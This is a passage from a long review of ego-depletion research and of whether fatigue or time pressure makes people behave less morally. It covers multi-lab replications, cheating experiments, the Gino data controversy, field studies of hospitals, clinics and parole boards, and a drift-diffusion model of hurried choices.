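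The depletion group made more errors, with a d of 0.10 (interval 0.01 to 0.19), and was slower by about the same amount. In most laboratories people got between a third and a half of the letters wrong, and an effect of 0.10 adds fewer than two errors per hundred letters. When the researchers left out 340 people who might have been guessing, the effect on speed rose to 0.16, but they had not planned this analysis.

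The largest project, reported in *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues, 2021), used tasks proposed by experts on depletion to try to address the complaint about unsuitable tasks. Kathleen Vohs is a longtime collaborator of Baumeister's. The 36 laboratories tested 3,531 people with one of two procedures.

Twenty laboratories used a letter-crossing task on paper. Everyone spent seven minutes crossing out every "e" on a page, which built up a habit. On a second page, for eight minutes, the control group kept crossing out every "e", while the depletion group had to follow new rules that depended on the neighbouring vowels. Everyone then traced figures, two of which were impossible, until they gave up or 20 minutes had passed. The other 16 laboratories had people write about a recent trip for five minutes. The depletion group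 could not use any word containing an "a" or an "n". Everyone then estimated unfamiliar quantities, such as the number of seeds in a watermelon.

The overall effect was 0.06, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.14. The data were 4.4 times as likely if there was no effect as under the researchers' alternative hypothesis of an effect around 0.30. This comparison provides little evidence about a much smaller effect, which Vohs and colleagues estimate would be about 0.08 if it exists.

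Their figure-tracing task is roughly comparable to the one in the radish experiment. People in the depletion group gave up after 985 seconds on average and the others after 1,012, a difference of 27 seconds, compared with more than ten minutes there. The 20-minute limit may have hidden part of the effect, because with averages so close to it, many people must still have been working when time ran out. But the radish group in 1998 gave up long before 20 minutes, so such a limit would not have hidden an effect that large.

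Vohs and colleagues excluded 30% of their participants under rules set in advance, far more than they had expected. Some of those rules removed people who made too many errors in the first task, and these may have included the most tired participants. With everyone included, the effect was statistically significant but still trivial, at 0.08.

Averaging the three projects, weighted by their precision, gives an effect of about 0.07, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.12. A few minutes of effort may therefore have a small effect, about a ninth of the 2010 estimate. *Searching for the bottom of the ego well*, a 2018 analysis of data from another multi-lab project, Many Labs 3, found no ego depletion.

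The effect could still differ between tasks in ways the average doesn't show. In 2019 Katie Garrison, Anna Finley and Brandon Schmeichel reported an effect of about 0.20 across two preregistered experiments with a total of more than 1,000 people. The experiments used a demanding writing task and tests of attention. No multi-lab project has repeated the radish experiment itself.

### Half an hour instead of ten minutes

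*Revisiting Ego Depletion* (Dang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) used a much longer first task. Participants did a demanding antisaccade task for 30 to 40 minutes, then a go/no-go task, in which people respond quickly to most signals but hold back for some. The researchers tested 2,078 people in 14 samples, some in laboratories and some online. They found effects of 0.31 to 0.35, which varied between samples hardly more than expected by chance, and a Bayes factor of more than 700 in favour of an effect.

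| Project | People | First task | Second task | Effect size d (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hagger and colleagues, 2016 | 2,141 | Finding letters on a screen, 7.5 minutes | Picking out a number | 0.04 (−0.07 to 0.15) |
| Dang and colleagues, 2021 | 1,775 | Naming ink colours, 256 words | Antisaccade | 0.10 (0.01 to 0.19) |
| Vohs and colleagues, 2021, letters | 1,216 after exclusions | Crossing out letters, 15 minutes | Impossible figures | 0.12 (−0.01 to 0.24) |
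| Vohs and colleagues, 2021, writing | 1,245 after exclusions | Writing without "a" or "n", 5 minutes | Estimating quantities | 0.01 (−0.10 to 0.12) |
| Dang and colleagues, 2025 | 2,078 | Antisaccade, 30 to 40 minutes | Go/no-go | 0.31 to 0.35 (about 0.09 either way) |

The 2025 effect is clearly larger than the average for the short tasks. Task length is the obvious explanation, but the projects also used different tasks, so comparing them does not prove it. Other evidence on length is mixed. The 2010 meta-analysis found larger effects after longer tasks, and an experiment published in 2017 found that mental effort reduced later physical performance only when the effort had lasted long enough. In 2021, however, Wanja Wolff and colleagues reported that task length made no difference to self-control. A direct test would randomly assign people to, say, 5, 15 or 40 minutes of the same task.

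A long first task doesn't always produce the depletion effect, either. In *Testing the ego-depletion effect in optimized conditions*, Radel, Gruet and Barzykowski (2019) had Polish students name ink colours for an hour. Before and after, the students pressed a left or right key according to the colour of a circle, which sometimes appeared on the side of the screen opposite the correct key. The researchers measured how much this mismatch slowed the students, since a larger delay suggests weaker control over the automatic response.

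In the first study, with 82 students, the delay grew from 17 to 25 milliseconds for those whose words and ink colours mostly clashed, and fell from 24 to 20 for those whose words always matched the ink. The difference between these changes was significant (p = 0.03), but the groups already differed at the start, so part of the change may be chance differences evening out. In the second study, 52 students were scheduled for both versions about a week apart. The researchers found no effect, and the delay became slightly smaller after the harder version. Practice may have masked an effect, since the students did better in their second session.

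### Did the failed replications deplete anyone?

Baumeister argues that an experiment tests his theory only if the first task leaves people depleted. He believes the 2016 project used a stripped-down task that did not deplete people, and that such failures account for nearly all of the negative results.

Dang (2016) makes a good case against the 2016 replication. In a commentary, he reanalysed its data and found that the depletion group was hardly more tired than the control group (d = 0.07). He also points out that the 1998 letter task first trained people to cross out every "e", which gave them a habit to resist later, and that the 2016 version left out this training.

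In *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications, and Sifting Signal from Noise*, Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2016) reply that participants still had to stop themselves from pressing the button whenever they saw an "e". They add that the project was not the work of sceptics, since all but one of the laboratories had expected an effect.

Baumeister's argument is less convincing for the 2021 projects. In both, the depletion group was more tired than the control group by about a quarter of a standard deviation. In the project by Vohs and colleagues, it also rated the first task as far more effortful, at 4.5 out of 7 compared with 2.6. The difference in effort was especially large for the writing task (a d of about 3), but its depletion effect was only 0.01. The letter-crossing task felt only slightly harder than its control version (0.46) but had a larger effect, 0.12. If too little effort explained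 the weak results, the writing task should have had the larger effect.

The second task might be to blame instead. Englert and Bertrams (2021) argue in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion* that estimating watermelon seeds doesn't measure self-control. The test was designed to help identify conditions such as dementia, and people score points for typical answers rather than accurate ones. This is a strong objection to the writing version. They also have milder doubts about the impossible figures, because giving up on an impossible task can be sensible. But even if only the letter-crossing version is a fair test, the upper end of its interval is 0.24, well below both the 2010 average and the 2025 result.

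Defenders also point to people who found the first task hardest. In Dang's reanalysis, people in the depletion group who reported more effort did worse on the second task, and in the project by Vohs and colleagues, the depletion effect was larger among people who reported more fatigue. Neither pattern shows that the first task caused the poor performance. People who struggle with one difficult task may struggle with the next one anyway, and the easy version given to the control group would not reveal who those people are.

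Baumeister's argument that the task was too short would also weaken the older evidence for the theory. Most of the earlier experiments used tasks that lasted between 4 and 10 minutes, and Hagger and Chatzisarantis note that their own task was about as long as many that had seemed to work. If such tasks are too short to deplete anyone, depletion can't explain the hundreds of earlier positive results with them either.

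Some of his other claims do not fit the data well:

- He says that tests run on computers tend to fail, and that live contact with an experimenter works better. But the successful 2025 project used computer tasks and tested some people online, while the letter-crossing experiment in 2021 used paper and an experimenter.
- He says that the journal's editor had Vohs and colleagues bury their significant result in an online supplement. The details are there, but the abstract of the paper reports the result.
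- He argues that luck cannot explain the published successes, because it would also have produced many results in the opposite direction. That would be true if researchers published everything. When they did, opposite results appeared: 13 of the 36 laboratories in the largest project found slightly better self-control in the depletion group.

He calls the 2025 effect medium or large. An effect of 0.31 to 0.35 is small by the usual convention, though larger than most effects in multi-lab replications.

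### Is it just fatigue?

Michael Inzlicht, a psychologist who took part in the 2021 project led by Vohs, accepts the 2025 result but interprets it differently. In *Congratulations, You've Discovered Fatigue*, he argues that the original theory described a special resource for self-control that a few minutes of effort could drain. An effect that needs 30 to 40 minutes of hard work looks to him like ordinary mental exhaustion, which psychologists have studied for more than a century. He therefore thinks the new result doesn't vindicate the many published findings from short tasks, and that researchers need to retest each of those claims.

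He is right about the short tasks. The success of a 40-minute task is no evidence that a five-minute one works, and the three large replications suggest that short tasks do very little. But he overstates the case when he says large replications found nothing at all. He mentions two and leaves out the 2021 project by Dang and colleagues, which found a small effect.

It is harder to decide whether the 2025 effect is just fatigue. By the convention that fatiguing tasks last more than 30 minutes, it belongs to research on fatigue. But the resource theory makes a more specific claim, that using self-control tires people more than other work does. Testing this requires a control group that does something equally long and dull but needs no self-control to do it. The experiments by Radel and colleagues came close, since both versions of their task lasted an hour and differed only in whether the words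 and colours clashed. Their results were mixed, so the specific claim lacks good support.

The two accounts also differ over why performance drops. In the original theory, depleted people are less able to control themselves, whereas Inzlicht thinks that tired people are less willing to make an effort. Radel and colleagues describe an experiment that supports his view: after two hours of a demanding task, people who unexpectedly learned that they could earn money performed as well as they had near the start. But Baumeister's revised theory, in which people save their remaining energy unless a reward makes it worth spending, predicts the same result. With this revision, it is hard to think of an ordinary two-task experiment that could distinguish the resource account from a loss of motivation.

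Participants' own reports do not help much in testing the motivational account. Vohs and colleagues asked people how motivated they had been during the second task and found a Bayes factor of 34 in favour of no difference between the groups. This would count against the account if the depletion group had done clearly worse, but it hardly did, so there was little for a loss of motivation to explain.

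According to another theory, self-control wears out mainly in people who believe that it does. Both 2021 projects measured these beliefs. Vohs and colleagues found that the beliefs made no clear difference. Dang and colleagues found that people who believed willpower was unlimited slowed down less, but the pattern disappeared when the researchers left out participants who might have been guessing.

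The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Inzlicht writes that he and Baumeister now agree that longer and harder tasks can affect later behaviour. Hagger and Chatzisarantis wrote in 2016 that they thought ego depletion was real and similar to mental fatigue, and that short tasks were the problem.

### How many people does an experiment need?

Researchers usually aim for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. With two equal groups, each group needs roughly 15.7 divided by the square of d. If d is 0.31, that is 15.7 ÷ 0.096, or about 164 people per group. An effect half that size would require four times as many people.

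| True effect (d) | Where the figure comes from | People needed for 80% power | Chance of a significant result with 45 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 2010 meta-analysis | about 84 | 55% |
| 0.31 | 2025 project, long task | about 330 | 18% |
| 0.10 | 2021 project by Dang and colleagues | about 3,140 | 6% |
| 0.06 | 2021 project by Vohs and colleagues | about 8,700 | 5% |

The typical older experiment was therefore far too small, even if its first task had been as exhausting as the one in 2025. If the true effect was 0.06, such an experiment was hardly more likely to find a significant result than if there had been no effect, and more than a quarter of significant results would have pointed in the wrong direction. Even the project by Vohs and colleagues, with 2,461 people in its main analysis, would detect that effect less than a third of the time. Its non-significant result is good evidence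 that the effect is small, but it can't show that it is exactly zero.

These numbers have not yet changed all research practice. *Oculomotor response inhibition and distractor suppression following prior self-control exertion in athletes*, a recent two-task experiment, compared groups totaling only about 62 people, so it had less than a one-in-four chance of detecting an effect of 0.31. *Illegitimate tasks and quiet quitting*, a recent paper about employees who have to do unreasonable work, still bases its argument on the idea that self-control is a finite pool.

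Nobody seems to have independently repeated the 2025 experiment and published the results yet. Baumeister stresses that its researchers had no connection to his own group. But several of them had worked on the 2021 project with Dang, who has argued since 2016 that the right tasks would reveal the effect. Other researchers could repeat the experiment with about 330 people. A version with an equally long and boring control task would help show whether self-control itself wears people out.

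## Do tired people behave less morally?

Tired people may cheat slightly more than rested people, but most of the evidence comes from small experiments with implausibly large effects. The best-known experiments used tiring tasks that lasted about six minutes, and large replications have since found that such short tasks hardly affect self-control. A preregistered experiment in schools used a longer task and found a much smaller increase in cheating. Studies of hospitals and parole boards cover many more decisions, but it is hard to tell whether people broke a moral norm, forgot something or made less effort.

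### Cheating after six minutes of effort

Mead, Baumeister and colleagues (2009), in *Too tired to tell the truth*, tested whether people cheat more after using self-control. According to Pacific Standard's *The Down Side of Self-Control*, the first experiment had 84 students write a short essay. Half had to avoid words containing "a" or "n", and the other half had the easier task of avoiding "x" and "z". All the students then searched for matching numbers, earning 25 cents per correct answer. Some had a supervisor score their work, while others scored it themselves and took their pay from an envelope of coins.

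After the easy essay, students who scored themselves claimed 25% more correct answers than those whose work was checked. After the hard essay, self-scorers claimed more than twice as many as those whose work was checked. However, if the four groups were equal in size, each had only 21 students. In the second experiment, students who had used self-control were also more likely to put themselves in a position where they could cheat.

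Gino, Schweitzer and colleagues (2011), in *Unable to resist temptation*, ran four more experiments. In three of them, students did either a demanding or an easy task, then the number-grid task from the Ten Commandments experiment, for 50 cents per solved grid. The students reported their own scores, but the researchers could match each report to the student's real score to count the cheats directly.

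| Experiment | Demanding task (6 minutes) | Cheated after the demanding task | Cheated after the easy task |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 101 people | Watching a silent video and ignoring words on the screen | 17 of 50 (34%) | 7 of 51 (14%) |
| Second, 97 people | Writing without "a" or "n" | 20 of 48 (42%) | 9 of 49 (18%) |
| Third, 65 people | Writing without "a" or "n" | 18 of 32 (56%) | 10 of 33 (30%) |

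Across the three experiments, 42% of people cheated after the demanding task and 20% after the easy one, an odds ratio of 3, or a d of about 0.6. In the 2025 replication of ego depletion, it took 30 to 40 minutes of hard work to produce an effect about half that size on a direct test of self-control. The demanding task in these three experiments lasted only six minutes, so its much larger effect on honesty is hard to explain.

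These tasks were therefore probably too short to count. The writing task is also nearly the same as the one that had almost no effect in the 2021 project by Vohs and colleagues. None of the large replications measured cheating, so they do not directly refute the 2011 results, but they remove the main reason to believe the explanation.

The demanding task might have affected cheating in some other way. For example, students who had struggled with an awkward essay may have felt they deserved more money. They reported moods no worse than the other students did, which counts against simple annoyance as the explanation.

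### Did the tired students overlook the moral question?

Gino and colleagues think depleted people cheat because they don't recognise that they face a moral choice. In the second experiment, students completed word fragments after the number task but before reporting their scores. Three of the fragments could become either a moral word or a neutral one, such as "moral" or "mural". Students who had done the hard essay wrote 1.06 moral words on average, compared with 1.63 for the others. Students who wrote fewer moral words cheated more.

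If this explanation is right, many of these students had an unreflective moral lapse, in which the norm never comes to mind. But the students already knew that they would report their own scores, so some may have decided to cheat first and thought less about ethics as a result. In the first experiment, the researchers note that participants' answers afterwards showed they were aware of the ethical side of the situation.

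In the third experiment, the demanding task increased cheating only among people who cared less about being a moral person. This would mean that depletion mostly affects people with a weaker commitment to the norm, but a sample of 65 is very small for comparing subgroups.

The fourth experiment tested whether resisting temptation is itself tiring. Ninety-two students did a Stroop task before and after a chance to cheat. The 32 who cheated did about as well the second time as the first, while the honest students did worse. But the students chose whether to cheat, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how hard they had worked on the number task.

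### Longer tasks and mixed results

The best experiment on this question is a large preregistered study in schools, reported in *Do exhausted primary school students cheat more?* The demanding task was a 20-minute questionnaire with maths problems. Students who had done it cheated about 4.4 percentage points more than the control group, compared with a difference of 23 points in the three experiments by Gino and colleagues.

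A typical laboratory experiment would rarely detect an effect of this size. If 20% of rested people cheat, an 80% chance of detecting a rise of 4.4 percentage points requires about 1,400 people in each group. The experiments in the table had at most 51. The school result is credible partly because it is modest, but it comes from children doing a single task. It also can't show whether using self-control matters more than being tired or fed up with maths.

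Smaller studies have mixed results. DeBono, Shmueli and Muraven, in *Rude and Inappropriate*, found that depleted people were more likely to misreport how many problems they had solved and to keep working after being told to stop. The effect was stronger when they were unlikely to be caught, which suggests that they could still weigh the consequences. *The effect of ego-depletion on college students' deceptive behavior* reports more deception after heavier depletion but only partial confirmation of its hypothesis.

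Tiredness could also make people behave more honestly, because some cheating takes effort. This may be why depletion reduced widely condemned cheating in the experiment by Yam, Chen and Reynolds. Improbable Research's *Too tired to cheat?* (2015) quotes them as attributing the result to "increased subjective fatigue". A person who is too tired to lie would look more honest in an experiment without having become more moral.

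Bialas, Boksem and colleagues (2025), in *Too Tired to be Honest*, announced a study that should be more informative because it tests two competing accounts of mental fatigue and dishonesty. In their pilot, the fatiguing task seemed to change how tired people felt. They planned to use the task again with a cheating test in which people look for differences between pictures. The study is to be a registered report, meaning a journal reviews the plan before data collection and agrees to publish the results whatever they are.

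### What is known about the data?

Francesca Gino co-wrote the 2009 and 2011 papers. Harvard revoked her tenure in May 2025 after an internal investigation found that her research relied on falsified data, as Carapezza (2025) reports in *In extremely rare move, Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties*. Gino denies misconduct.

The case began when the researchers behind the blog Data Colada took their concerns to Harvard in 2021. *Data Falsificada (Part 1)* (Uri, Joe and Leif, 2023) introduced their evidence of fraud in four of Gino's papers. They wrote that they believed many more contained fake data, "perhaps dozens", but that belief is not evidence against any particular paper. Harvard's investigators later produced a 1,288-page report. *Harvard's Gino Report Reveals How A Dataset Was Altered* (Simmons, 2024) compares two files from that report: the posted data for one study in a 2020 paper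 and the file from Gino's survey account. Simmons argues that the differences show how somebody altered the data to produce the published result.

A federal judge dismissed all eight of Gino's claims against Harvard in November 2026. He found that Harvard's decision had "a substantial contemporaneous evidentiary basis" (Chavez, 2026, *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino's Claims, Averting Trial*). He stressed that the ruling did not decide whether she had committed misconduct. Gino has since asked him to reconsider one claim. Harvard's counterclaim, which accuses her of giving the university a falsified dataset in her defence, is still pending. *Metadata Falsificada* (Simonsohn, 2026) describes a report in which a forensic expert hired by Harvard concluded that someone had backdated a data file Gino had presented as the correct one.

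None of these findings concerns the two depletion papers. The papers in the Harvard case date from 2012, 2014, 2015 and 2020 (Chavez and Devine Guzmán, 2026, *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling*).

A separate project, Many Co-Authors, asked Gino's collaborators where the data for their joint papers came from and posted their answers without checking them. Its list does not record Gino as having helped collect the data for either of the two studies in the 2009 paper. Mead and Schweitzer said she was involved in collecting the data for all four studies in the 2011 paper, while Dan Ariely, the other co-author, said he did not know. All three say they never had the raw data and don't have what they would need to reproduce the results. Mead added in November 2023 that Schweitzer had asked Gino for the data, that Gino had replied it would take some time, and that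 the co-authors would decide what to do once they had it.

These answers mean that three of the four authors could not vouch for the 2011 data themselves, but they are not evidence that anyone falsified the data. Together with the small samples and the surprisingly large effects, this is a good reason to give the 2011 paper very little weight. The 2009 paper has the same statistical weaknesses, but its co-authors' answers raise no similar question about its data.

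### Are people more honest in the morning?

If ordinary life wears down self-control, people should behave less morally as the day goes on. Kouchaki and Smith (2014) tested this in four experiments, reported in *The Morning Morality Effect*.

The first two experiments, with 62 students in each analysis, showed students squares with dots on both sides of a diagonal line and asked which side had more. Answering "right" paid ten times as much as "left", whether or not it was correct. In 34 of the 100 squares, the left side clearly had more dots. In the first experiment, students in afternoon sessions gave the false but profitable answer to 24 of these on average, compared with 20 in the morning. In the second, the averages were 20 and 16. However, the students had chosen their own sessions, so the less scrupulous ones may have preferred afternoons.

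The other two experiments randomly assigned adults to a morning or an afternoon. In the third, 65% of people in the afternoon sent a partner a false message to earn an extra 25 cents, compared with 43% in the morning. In the fourth, people in the afternoon claimed to have solved an average of 4.5 of ten impossible puzzles, while people in the morning claimed 2.6. Random assignment makes these results more convincing, but 21% of the people assigned in the third experiment and 29% of those who signed up for the fourth never completed the second part. The final samples were 102 and 48 people.

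All four differences are significant, but three have p-values between 0.018 and 0.044. Even if the true effects were as large as the observed ones, experiments of these sizes would all produce significant results only about one time in six. Bartoš looked for this suspicious pattern in other research on cheating.

Kouchaki and Smith attribute the effect to people using up their self-control during the day. In the third experiment, people reported more mental fatigue in the afternoon than in the morning, but the averages were only 3.2 and 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 7. Morning and afternoon also differ in other ways, such as when people last ate and what their body clock is doing. In 2014 Brian Gunia, Christopher Barnes and Sunita Sah reported that early risers cheated more late at night than in the morning, while people who naturally stay up late tended to cheat more in the morning. If that is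 right, the time of day matters because some people are sleepy at that hour, whereas Kouchaki and Smith's theory predicts that everyone should behave worse as the day goes on.

Findings also differ on who is most vulnerable. In the fourth experiment by Kouchaki and Smith, the afternoon had a larger effect on people who rarely make excuses for bad behaviour. Gino and colleagues found nearly the opposite, since depletion made no clear difference to people who cared most about being moral. The first pattern fits the idea that tiredness causes moral lapses, because people who accept a norm have more room to behave worse. But both patterns come from comparing subgroups within samples of 48 and 65 people, so neither is reliable.

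### Lost sleep

Kouchaki and Smith describe 2011 research by Barnes, Schaubroeck, Huth and Ghumman in which people who reported sleeping less on a given night showed less self-control on a mental task the next day. In a separate sample, people who slept less behaved less ethically at work. These are correlations, and a heavy workload or a family crisis could both reduce people's sleep and lead them to behave less ethically.

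Researchers have since studied changes in sleep that people do not choose. In 2012 David Wagner, Barnes and two colleagues looked at the start of daylight saving time, when clocks go forward and many people lose some sleep. They found that people spent more time on entertainment websites the following Monday. This is better evidence that lost sleep causes the change, but browsing the web at work is mostly a way of avoiding effort. Whether it breaks a moral norm depends on the job and on what the employee thinks of it.

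Eti Ben Simon and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, reported in 2022 that people were less willing to help others after a night without sleep. They also analysed more than three million charitable donations in the United States and found that giving fell by about a tenth after the clocks went forward. For most donors, not giving on a particular day isn't a moral lapse, because they have no duty to give then and may do so later. The laboratory result on helping is more relevant, but missing a whole night's sleep is far more extreme than an ordinary tiring day.

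### Hospital shifts

Hospital hand washing is a better test because staff know the rule and the reason for it. In 2015 Hengchen Dai, Katherine Milkman, David Hofmann and Bradley Staats published an analysis of electronic records from more than 4,000 caregivers in 35 American hospitals. Compliance with hand-washing rules fell by 8.7 percentage points over a typical 12-hour shift. It fell faster when the work was more intense, and staff who had longer breaks between shifts complied more often.

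The benefit of time off suggests that fatigue plays a part. But busy staff are also short of time, so the effect of work intensity could be due to haste as much as tiredness.

The dispenser sensors show only that someone did not wash, not why. A nurse who means to wash but forgets after an interruption has made a slip, an unintended failure to carry out a routine. One who remembers the rule, accepts that it protects patients and still walks past the sink has committed a moral lapse. Tiredness could cause either. Still, of the field studies, this one is the most likely to include many moral lapses, because the rule is clear and breaking it can harm a particular patient.

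### Antibiotics at the end of a clinic

In 2014, Jeffrey Linder and colleagues found a similar pattern in antibiotic prescribing. They examined nearly 22,000 visits to American primary care practices for respiratory infections, many of which antibiotics do not help. The odds of a prescription were 26% higher in the fourth hour of a morning or afternoon session than in the first. If 42% of patients received antibiotics in the first hour, about 48% would in the fourth.

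Linder and colleagues suggest that making decisions wears clinicians down, so they choose the easy option. Writing a prescription is often quicker than explaining to a disappointed patient why it would not help. This looks more like reduced effort than dishonesty. It is arguably still a moral lapse if the clinician knows the drug is useless and prescribes it to end the visit, since unnecessary antibiotics cause side effects and encourage resistant bacteria. If the clinician is too tired to think carefully and overestimates the chance of a bacterial infection, it is a mistake. Clinicians may also be running late by the fourth hour, so time pressure could explain part of the increase.

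### Did hungry judges refuse parole?

The most famous field study is also the least convincing. In 2011 Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso analysed 1,112 rulings by Israeli parole boards led by eight judges. The judges worked in three sessions a day, separated by food breaks, and granted about 65% of requests at the start of each session but almost none at the end. The researchers suggested that repeated decisions tire judges, so they fall back on the easier choice of leaving the prisoner in prison.

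This explanation holds only if the order of cases is unrelated to their merits. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard replied that the boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and that prisoners without a lawyer usually went last within each group. Those prisoners won parole 15% of the time, compared with 35% for prisoners with a lawyer. Danziger and colleagues answered that the pattern remained when they accounted for legal representation. That is plausible, because switching from prisoners with lawyers to prisoners without them would lower the rate only to about 15%, and the observed rate fell almost to zero.

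Andreas Glöckner identified a more serious problem in 2016. Favourable rulings took about seven minutes and unfavourable ones about five, so a judge who avoids starting a long case just before a break will tend to end each session with refusals, even if he isn't tired. Glöckner's simulations showed that this kind of planning could produce a drop in favourable rulings about as large as the one observed.

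The effect is suspiciously large. A fall from 65% to 5% corresponds to a d of about 2, roughly six times the effect of half an hour or more of demanding work in the 2025 replication. As the psychologist Daniël Lakens has argued, people would notice an effect this strong in everyday life without a study.

Even if tiredness explained the refusals, they might not be moral lapses. A judge who refuses parole because he can no longer concentrate on the file is making less effort, and may sincerely believe that refusal is the cautious choice. He lapses only if he accepts that every prisoner deserves a proper hearing and still denies one to the last prisoners. We cannot tell from the rulings which of these happened.

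## How could pressure lead to a lapse?

Pressure could lead to a lapse in at least five ways. People may fail to notice the moral side of the situation, put another duty first, fail to restrain an impulse, be less willing to make an effort, or settle for less evidence before they act. There is fairly good evidence that haste changes what people notice and look at. In a simple mathematical model of settling for less evidence, the same deadline makes some people less honest and others more honest. This could explain why experiments on hurried cheating have had conflicting results, but only if researchers can predict which effect a deadline will have on a given person.

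### Five routes

The customer with 15 dollars too much change could keep it for any of these reasons. She may put the money away without counting it. She may see the mistake but rush off because she has promised to collect a child from school. She may want the money and pocket it before she can restrain herself. She may be too tired to explain the mistake to a sleepy cashier. Or she may act on her first thought, that the café won't miss it, and leave without thinking further.

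All five look the same to the cashier, but they differ in what the customer should remember and feel later, and in what would have changed her behaviour:

| Route | Later recall | Guilt | Effect of a reminder | Effect of extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral feature not noticed | Poor, or people grasp it only when asked | Little at the time, perhaps regret on finding out | Large if it points to the feature, small if it only repeats the norm | Helps people who use it to look |
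| Another duty wins | Good, including the reason for not acting | Unease, but people defend the choice | Small, because they already had the norm in mind | Helps if they can then meet both duties |
| Impulse not restrained | Good | Strong, and soon afterwards | Modest, and only at the moment of temptation | Helps if the impulse fades |
| Less willing to make an effort | Vague on details | Mild, with excuses | Small, unless it gives them a stronger reason to care | Small without rest or a reward |
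| Settling for less evidence | Good for the first consideration, poor for later ones | Appears once people think it over | Large if it comes before the decision | Moves people towards what they would choose on reflection, honest or not |

These predictions are inferences from what goes wrong on each route, not established findings. Those about recall and guilt are harder to test because people may reshape their memories to excuse themselves. Reminders and extra time make better tests because researchers can assign them at random.

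Someone who fails to notice a need, or who puts another duty first, has not necessarily lapsed. The hurried students in Darley and Batson's study seem to have fallen into these two groups.

### Noticing and looking

*Deception under Time Pressure* (Konrad, Lohse and Simon, 2017; journal version 2018) describes an experiment that separated noticing the chance to lie from deciding whether to lie. The 411 participants, mostly students in Munich, did not know in advance that they could lie. Each drew either €4 or €10 in a computerised lottery, then learned that their pay would depend only on the amount they reported. One group had eight seconds to report it, and the other had to think for a minute first. Among people who had drawn €4 and reported in time, 23% of the hurried group and 35% of the other group claimed €10.

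Afterwards the researchers asked whether people had been aware that they could pick whichever answer served them best. Only 40% of the hurried group said yes, compared with 65% of the others. Among those who said yes, the two groups lied about equally often (49% and 47%). So haste seems to have reduced lying by making people less likely to notice that they could lie.

The hurried group then had a minute to reconsider, and its share of lies rose from 23% to 49%. This was higher than the share in the group that had a minute from the start, so the offer of a second report may itself have led people to think a different answer was acceptable.

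The comparison among people who noticed is less reliable than the main result. People who spot an opportunity within eight seconds may differ from those who need a minute. With about 75 people in each group, the true difference could also be around 15 percentage points in either direction. Honest people might also prefer to say that they never thought of lying. But there was a similar gap in reported awareness (43% and 61%) among people who had drawn €10 and so had nothing to gain by lying.

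Failing to notice something can make behaviour worse, as when a hurried person overlooks a sick man and so does not help him. It can also prevent a lapse, if the person overlooks a chance to lie.

People can also choose not to find out how their decisions affect others. In *I'm in a hurry, I don't want to know!* (Jarke-Neuert and Lohse, 2022), 212 students chose between €8 and €5 for themselves. Taking the €8 left another participant with €2 instead of €5, but the students could see this only if they clicked a button, which cost nothing. An eight-second limit reduced the share who clicked from 58% to 26% and raised the share who took the €8 from 66% to 87%. When the screen showed everyone's payoffs from the start, a time limit made little difference, with 59% taking the €8 under a limit and 53% without one. The counts suggest that the time limit mattered more when people had to click to see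 the other person's payoff, though the evidence for this is not strong (p is about 0.04).

Jarke-Neuert and Lohse conclude that people in a hurry avoid information that might make the decision harder. In a follow-up experiment, hurried people also skipped information about their own payoffs. They needed no excuse to ignore that, which suggests that a deadline does more than give people an excuse for not finding out how their choice affects others. If someone accepts that they ought to check whether a choice will hurt others, skipping the check is arguably a lapse in itself.

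Even people who do look may see only some of the relevant information. In *The Games We Play*, Teoh and Hutcherson (2022) ran two preregistered studies with 304 people. Participants repeatedly chose whether they and a partner would get $50 each or some other split. Two boxes on the screen hid the amounts in the other split until participants opened them with the mouse. Participants had up to 3 seconds to decide in some rounds (1.5 in the second study) and up to 10 in others. Half of them played a dictator game, and the rest played an ultimatum game, in which the partner could reject the choice and leave both players with nothing.

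Time pressure made dictator players more likely to look at their own amount first, and ultimatum players more likely to look at their partner's first. The pattern was weak in the first study (100 people) and clear in the second (204 people). Hurried players also decided more often after opening only one box, and their choices were more closely linked to the amount they saw first. Those who saw their partner's amount first were more likely to be generous.

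In both studies, dictator players were less generous under time pressure. For a player who would otherwise choose generously half of the time, the rate would fall to about 45% in the first study and 43% in the second. Ultimatum players' generosity did not change in the first study and fell somewhat in the second. But the difference between the games in the second study was borderline (p = 0.054), and it largely disappeared when the researchers included choices from players who had opened neither box. An earlier experiment, *Attentional priorities drive effects of time pressure on altruistic choice*, found that time pressure reduced generous choices from 41% to 37%, but neither of its two replications found a drop.

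The results on where people look are firmer than those on generosity, but they do not prove that looking changed the choices. A generous person may open the partner's box first because they already care what is in it. Teoh and Hutcherson acknowledge that they did not directly test whether looking affected choice, and rely on other experiments in which attention did. A direct test would randomly vary which amount hurried people see first.

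A change in attention can reverse the effect that the dual-process picture predicts. *The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics* describes an experiment by Lindner and Rose in which time pressure made people less biased towards immediate payments. The participants seem to have paid more attention to the size of the payments than to their timing.

Cognitive load might work differently from haste. Teoh and Hutcherson suggest that people doing a memory task may forget what they have seen, which would make their choices less consistent without pushing them all in one direction.

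### A model of settling for less evidence

Psychologists often describe quick choices with the drift-diffusion model, in which a person gathers evidence until there is enough for one of two options. "Evidence" means anything that counts for or against an option, including any money to be gained by cheating. The running balance of evidence, X, starts at z, between the limits 0 and a. If X reaches a, the person acts honestly, and if it reaches 0, the person cheats.

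In each short interval of length dt, X changes by v × dt plus random noise with a variance of dt (this is what "unit noise" means). The drift rate v describes how strongly the considerations favour honesty on balance, and it is negative if they favour cheating. The starting point z is the person's initial leaning, and the distance a between the limits represents caution. The chance P of an honest choice is

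P = (1 − exp(−2vz)) / (1 − exp(−2va)),

where exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x.

The formula holds because the average value of exp(−2vX) stays constant as X moves. This quantity starts at exp(−2vz) and ends at exp(−2va) if the person is honest, which has probability P, or at 1 if the person cheats, which has probability 1 − P. Setting the starting value equal to the average final value and solving for P gives the formula. If v is zero, the considerations balance and P is z/a.

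Time pressure should make people accept less evidence, so suppose that it halves both a and z. Two cases show what can happen:

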